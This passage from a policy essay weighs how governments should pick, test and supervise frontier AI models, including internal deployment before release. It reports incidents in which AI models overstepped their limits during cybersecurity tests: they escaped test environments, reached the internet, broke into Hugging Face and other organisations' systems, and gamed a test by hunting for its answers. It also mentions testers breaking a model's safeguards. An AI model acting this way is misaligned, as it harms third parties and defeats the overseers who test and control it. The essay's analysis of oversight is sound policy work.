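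Lawmakers therefore have to decide what the threshold is for. They should keep raising it if they want to cover only the most advanced models, but keep lowering it if they want to cover every model that can help someone make a biological weapon, so one threshold can't serve both purposes.

### Other ways to choose which models to regulate

A capability threshold addresses the danger directly. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by capability and sets no compute figure. But someone has to build and test a model before its capability is known, and a weak test can miss a dangerous skill. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports a July 2026 warning from Britain's AISI that lower-budget evaluations can understate a model's cyber abilities. A regulator would also have to decide which of the thousands of available models to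 test.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes comparing models by perplexity, which developers can measure earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, and lower scores are better. Under the plan described in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they had better ways of monitoring their models.

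Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects improvements in pre-training methods. But Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and test on different data, so a regulator could not directly compare the scores they report.

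Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than models. A law could cover any developer that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing. They expect this would cover five to ten American firms. Spending is easier to check than a disputed compute total, and the duties could cover company-wide matters such as sabotage by insiders. American law already regulates many banks and insurers this way. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

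This would probably catch the first company to develop a dangerous new ability, because being first is expensive. But it might miss a small company that reached the same ability cheaply two years later and could publish its model's weights just as easily as a large company.

An authority could fill that gap by designating particular models, as the European Commission can. Designation is flexible, but it only works if officials know which models to examine. Caputo thinks this is manageable while a few well-known companies lead the field, but that it would become much harder if many more joined them.

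The best arrangement would combine these tests. Developers with high spending or high compute would have to report early, capability tests would determine their duties, and designation would cover dangerous models that the first two missed. Model M's developer would have to report under the compute rule. A smaller rival that matched M next year could still face the same duties, but only if someone noticed its capabilities.

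### Staff, money and access to models

Noticing takes skilled people. The table compares the EU's AI Office with the testing bodies in the United States and Britain. The figures come mainly from Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* and the website of the AI Security Institute.

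| | EU AI Office | CAISI (United States) | AISI (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 140, with over 40 on AI safety | Less than a third of AISI's | Over 100 technical staff |
| Money | Part of the Commission's budget | About $15 million in 2026, including part of a loan | £66 million a year |
| Access to models | Can demand it by law | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Work so far | First formal requests for information in August 2026 | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models | Regular tests before and after release |

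AISI is the best evidence that a government can test frontier models well. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and they got past the safeguards on a new ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. They report such problems to the companies, which try to fix them. In October 2026, the British government promised the institute another £120 million (AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

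But AISI relies on voluntary access to models, which can easily lapse. In a September letter, it said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. By October, AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

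CAISI has capable staff but little money or authority. The Commerce Department has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's restricted models days before the June shutdown, but that the results had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders. A House bill would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

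The EU has the opposite problem, with strong legal powers but too few people to use them. The AI Office's two units for compliance and frontier safety employ 71 people, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027. The research group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

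Hiring is slow too. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in September 2025 that the Office still had no lead scientific adviser, nine months after applications closed. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had the job by the time the Commission's powers began.

### The speed of laws and the speed of models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when OpenAI's best model was GPT-3. It gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026, a year after those rules began to apply. Models improved a great deal during that year. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) compares models by how long the programming tasks they can complete take a person. GPT-5, from August 2025, managed tasks of about three hours. Claude Opus 4.6, from the following February, managed tasks of about twelve hours,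 though METR's range for it runs from 5 to 66 hours.

Legislation will never keep pace with that, but a law that gives an agency lasting powers doesn't need rewriting for each new model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, 27 days after its enforcement powers began. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some requests concerned model safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

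The next stage has been slower. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the test intrusions they disclosed in July, and was still assessing the answers in early December. Formal investigations may open that month or in January, according to the Greek news report *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* from Newsit. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the meantime.

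Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants the Commission to focus on the few companies with the most capable models rather than wait for a major incident. Touzet told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

Testing can be much quicker than investigation. AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. The US government acted within about a day of Amazon's warning in June, but without publishing its evidence. A sensible law would separate testing from investigation. Testers could report within days, and a temporary emergency restriction of the kind Anthropic has proposed could protect the public while officials took longer to decide on a fine.

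### Industry influence, politics and secret rules

Regulators can come to serve the companies they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. Testers who depend on access that companies grant voluntarily have a reason to be lenient, just as auditors do when they hope to be rehired. Large developers can also afford to send specialists to every consultation.

CAISI has an additional conflict. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include both evaluating models for national security risks and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the centre out of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. Moving it would help, but a legal right to examine models would do more, because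 testers would no longer need to stay on good terms with developers. Waiting periods like those proposed for outside evaluators, and public records of meetings, would also reduce the companies' influence.

Political interference is the more immediate problem in Washington. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Observers attributed this partly to hostility towards Anthropic, according to Transformer. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. By November, the centre still had no permanent head, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Supporters think closer ties could bring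 the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to suit the president or the industry.

Establishing CAISI in law would make it harder for a president to sideline, but it wouldn't stop a president from ignoring its advice. Anthropic proposed that an agency with the power to block models should hold equally capable models to the same standards and be subject to fast court review. Those limits would restrain favouritism more directly. The agency should also have to publish its standard and explain how a model failed to meet it.

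EU law already contains some of these protections. When the Commission formally requests information from a model provider, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. Such rules slow officials down, but they help the Commission answer President Trump's accusation that it uses technology law to target American companies. Its answer will be stronger if it treats European and Chinese developers the same way as American ones.

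Secret criteria weaken all these protections, because a company can't show that officials misapplied a rule it has never seen. In June, a senator raised the reported halt to CAISI's public reports with two senior White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency runs crash tests and publishes the results.

Security does not require this much secrecy. AISI publishes much of its research while working closely with British security agencies, and the US government could do the same.

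### Companies have many of the same faults

Defenders of public control reply that returning the decision to developers would not remove these problems. Companies also keep evidence secret. METR recently investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. METR said the removed material included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

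Companies can be slow too. Anthropic, for example, was slow to notice that its biological filters were missing. Leaving judgment to developers also doesn't avoid the problem of industry capture, because developers already have the industry's interests. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that democratic institutions should do it.

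Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and a court can order a government to explain its decisions. People can switch to another AI developer, but that does little for someone harmed by a model they never used.

Elections are a limited check on these decisions, because they come years apart and are rarely decided by how a government handled one model. People abroad can't vote in them either, so British voters could do nothing about American pressure to keep models from AISI. A government's mistakes can also have broader effects than a company's, because a bad rule can bind every developer. Public authority is worth having only if the protections work in practice. The current American system has few of them, so developers have good reason to distrust it, but the fault is in that system's design, and Congress could fix it.

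### How to find out who judges better

Researchers could directly compare how well developers, government testers and independent evaluators judge a model. Before its release, all three would examine the same version with the same time and computing budget. Each would record which dangerous abilities it had found and how long it expected the safeguards to last. A year later, researchers could open the records and count the dangers each group missed and the false alarms it raised.

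The developer of Model M might predict that the model's biology filters would hold for six months, while government testers expected a jailbreak within a week. Who was right about one model would prove little, but a consistent pattern over twenty models would be hard to dismiss. If developers were usually more accurate, legislators should hesitate before letting officials overrule them.

Researchers could test fairness by checking whether the agency treated models with similar results alike, regardless of their makers' lobbying, nationality or relations with the government. To do this, they would need the agency's decisions and reasons. An agency that restricted one company's model while ignoring an equivalent from a favoured rival would confirm the critics' fears, even if the restriction was justified.

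The Commission's possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would usefully test its speed. If it reached a well-reasoned decision by the summer of 2027 and the EU's courts later upheld it, that would be strong evidence that a regulator can act while its decision still matters. If the Commission needs two years, customers will probably have stopped using the models involved by then.

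## Should control apply at release or earlier?

Even a skilled and fair reviewer can assess a model too late. The American review and the risk assessment under the EU's Code of Practice both come before a model's release, but by then the company's staff may have been using it for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to Pistillo's (2025) *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*.

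Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Employees may use the model to write code, review security or help design its successor. AI researchers generally assume that companies keep their most capable models for this kind of work.

A model can do harm at this stage even if it has no customers. A spy may steal the weights, an employee may misuse the model, or the model may damage something while doing a task staff gave it. Access can also spread further than the company intended. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors got into Mythos while it was restricted, then let colleagues use it.

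### Incidents during testing in 2026

In July, models taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests got out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the break-in mainly to a research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had never intended to release that model, so a check at release would never have examined it.

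Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the models' behaviour. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. Their assignment therefore excluded the warning signs from earlier weeks.

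Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model that Anthropic did not plan to release generally.

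Government testers had a similar problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test at Britain's AISI in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Meta has also disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment.

It is hard to tell how common such incidents are. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* notes that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate is low, but developers run many tests, and the next model to get out may be more capable.

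### Does the AI Act cover models in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It was less clear whether either company had broken a European rule. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models generally begin when a provider places a model on the market, and two exemptions protect research:

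- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market or into service.
- Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development.

OpenAI's research model seems to fit the exemption in Article 2(8), since OpenAI was testing it and never meant to sell it. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The companies may challenge this reading, since some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. Article 2(8) gives the official some support because it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, though the companies can reply that they never meant to test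 in the real world.

The Commission has a stronger argument about models that were already on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July intrusion, and OpenAI had started releasing GPT-5.6 in late June. If Sol was on the European market when the intrusion happened, OpenAI already had a duty to assess and reduce its systemic risks, and the Code of Practice extends that work throughout a model's life. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

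Commentators disagree about whether the Act covers an unreleased model that staff use every day. The law firm Weil says in *Are you a GPAI model provider* that it generally does not, provided the model is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, thinks the Act covers much of this use. He argues that a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a working system and puts that system into service for its own staff.

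Both rely on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. It treats a model as marketed once its provider puts a system containing it into service, but exempts purely internal processes under the conditions that Weil gives. The exemption therefore depends largely on the meaning of "essential". A company would struggle to argue that a model was inessential if it wrote much of the code for the company's next product.

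The exemption for scientific research raises a similar problem. Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats controlled experiments using less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific research, and scaling up a factory process as product development. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific research, while using a powerful model to improve the next commercial one would not. This seems a sensible distinction, although AI has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit.

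Even this broad reading would exclude most testing done before staff start using a model. It is also unclear how far the Act applies to a model that a company uses only in the United States. A developer might avoid the rules by keeping the model and its output away from European offices. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act.

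The gaps affect reporting too. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the July intrusion into Hugging Face, but that future incidents may not be reportable. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, has a wider gap. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to shut down their most powerful models, but according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require reports only of serious events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". That wording would exclude the Hugging Face intrusion.

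*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the Commission's October requests to the two companies as an investigation, but the formal proceedings that Bloomberg expects had not opened by early December. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. A decision against the companies could establish that the Act covers at least some testing incidents, but would not create a routine check on unreleased models.

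### Checks that do not wait for a launch

Helen Toner, who heads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, wants to stop treating public release as the main safety checkpoint. She told Axios that companies have strong commercial reasons to launch fast, so any test or approval required before release is likely to be rushed. She would instead regularly assess the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, and wants a technically capable government agency to work closely with developers.

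If companies finish models at random times, a quarterly assessment reaches a new model after about six and a half weeks on average and 13 weeks at most. GPT-4 would have gone through two assessments before its release. But the events that METR and Redwood studied took only one week, much less than the 13 weeks between assessments. Assessors should therefore also examine any model that is clearly stronger than the last one they examined when a company starts using it.

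Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies based on their spending, which would make supervision continuous. Their sample law sets the threshold at $1 billion spent on advanced AI research in the previous year or planned for the current one. They argue that AI developers are like banks, because a failure in the company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

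This approach would cover dangers that a test of one model can miss. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but together they could be. Other examples include a company that uses an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, and one that fails to protect a discovery that would help a foreign rival build powerful models. A supervisor could examine all of these cases without deciding which model was over a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the supervisor could order a company to do.

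California already requires some information about internal models. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must cover internal use in its published framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The three-month schedule is close to Toner's timetable, but the company assesses the risk itself, and the office cannot order it to stop using a model.

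Anthropic's Risk Reports also cover some models that the company never releases, but its own executives decide whether staff may keep using them.

| Approach | When a check happens | Who gains power | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | About every quarter | A government agency and outside auditors | Control over when outsiders first see a model |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Throughout the year | A supervisor of the whole company | Some privacy in how it runs its research |
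| SB 53 | Usually every three months | State officials, who receive information | Some secrecy, but no decisions |
| Anthropic's policy | Every three to six months | The board, the Trust and some outside reviewers | Some secrecy, under rules it can amend |

Developers might also benefit from continuing supervision. If assessors already knew a developer's models well, it could launch a new one without waiting for them to assess it from scratch.

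### Why release remains a useful checkpoint

Customers, journalists and rivals notice when a company releases a model, but outsiders usually can't tell when its engineers start using one. A rule on internal use therefore depends on the company reporting honestly or on inspectors having access to its systems.

Release is also when most people gain access to the model. If one person in 100,000 is a would-be attacker, as assumed earlier for Model M, a million customers would include about ten, but the chance of finding any among 3,000 employees is about 3%. An employee may have fewer filters to get past, but the company knows who its employees are and can watch what they do. This is a strong argument for control at release when the risk is misuse by people, but a much weaker one when the risk is theft or a model acting outside its instructions, because both can happen before a model has any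 customers.

Earlier supervision can also interfere with research. Developers try many versions of a model and abandon most of them, so asking permission for each experiment would slow work on safety as well as on capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a model's abilities are hardest to judge during training and may not be settled until it ends. They also warn that if finding a dangerous ability brought a company under regulation, the company would have a reason not to look for one. They use this to argue for regulating companies by their spending, but it applies equally to any rule that would stop training after a test found such an ability.

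Outside testers also create risks. All three incidents that Anthropic found involved a testing partner, and another happened at AISI. More frequent assessments would mean more tests with reduced safeguards, more people with access and more chances to misconfigure a test environment. A government that requires such tests should also set standards for containing them.

Open models need a check before release, whatever the schedule for checking internal models. There is no later point for a check once the weights are published, and a company could finish a model and publish it between two regular assessments.

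For hosted models, the two kinds of control work well together. The few largest developers could report incidents in testing and let assessors examine their strongest internal models, without needing approval for ordinary experiments. A check before launch could then focus on the filters and who would get access. This arrangement would have given outsiders some view of OpenAI's research model, but the company's own monitoring would still have had to catch the intrusion as it happened.

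### If Model M never leaves the company

Suppose M's developer decides not to sell the model but lets its own researchers use it without biology filters. An employee could then ask M for help with a weapon, and there may be no law requiring the company to tell anyone that the model exists.

SB 53 would not apply, because M's training compute is below the state's threshold. In Europe, the company could argue that M served only internal processes, especially if no one in a European office used it. Even a company with Anthropic's policy might not have to include M in a Risk Report as an internal model, because the policy's test for internal models concerns sabotage and automated research, and M's danger is biological.

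Toner's approach would include M in the next quarterly assessment if M was the company's most capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would cover the company if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, which is uncertain for a company with $2 billion in revenue. A supervisor might then ask for filters, records of what staff asked M and better protection for the weights. None of these measures would require the company to delete M or stop its research.

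### Evidence on the right time to check

Other developers could start by repeating Anthropic's search of its test records. If each published how many runs it had checked and in how many a model reached an outside system, researchers could compare rates and see whether they rise as models get stronger. Researchers would also need reports of theft, staff misuse and near misses, which companies have little reason to publish voluntarily.

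A trial could compare regular testing of internal models with testing just before release. For a year, independent assessors would examine each large developer's strongest internal model every quarter and test every new model again just before launch. They would record when they first found each serious problem, whether it had already caused harm, and how much research time the assessments took.

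If the quarterly checks rarely found anything that the launch tests would have missed or caught too late, legislators should keep focusing on release. If they repeatedly found dangerous models that had been in use for months, or that the company never planned to launch, a check at release would be too late. The trial should also count any incidents that the extra testing caused, since a programme that let out more models than it caught would be worse than no programme.
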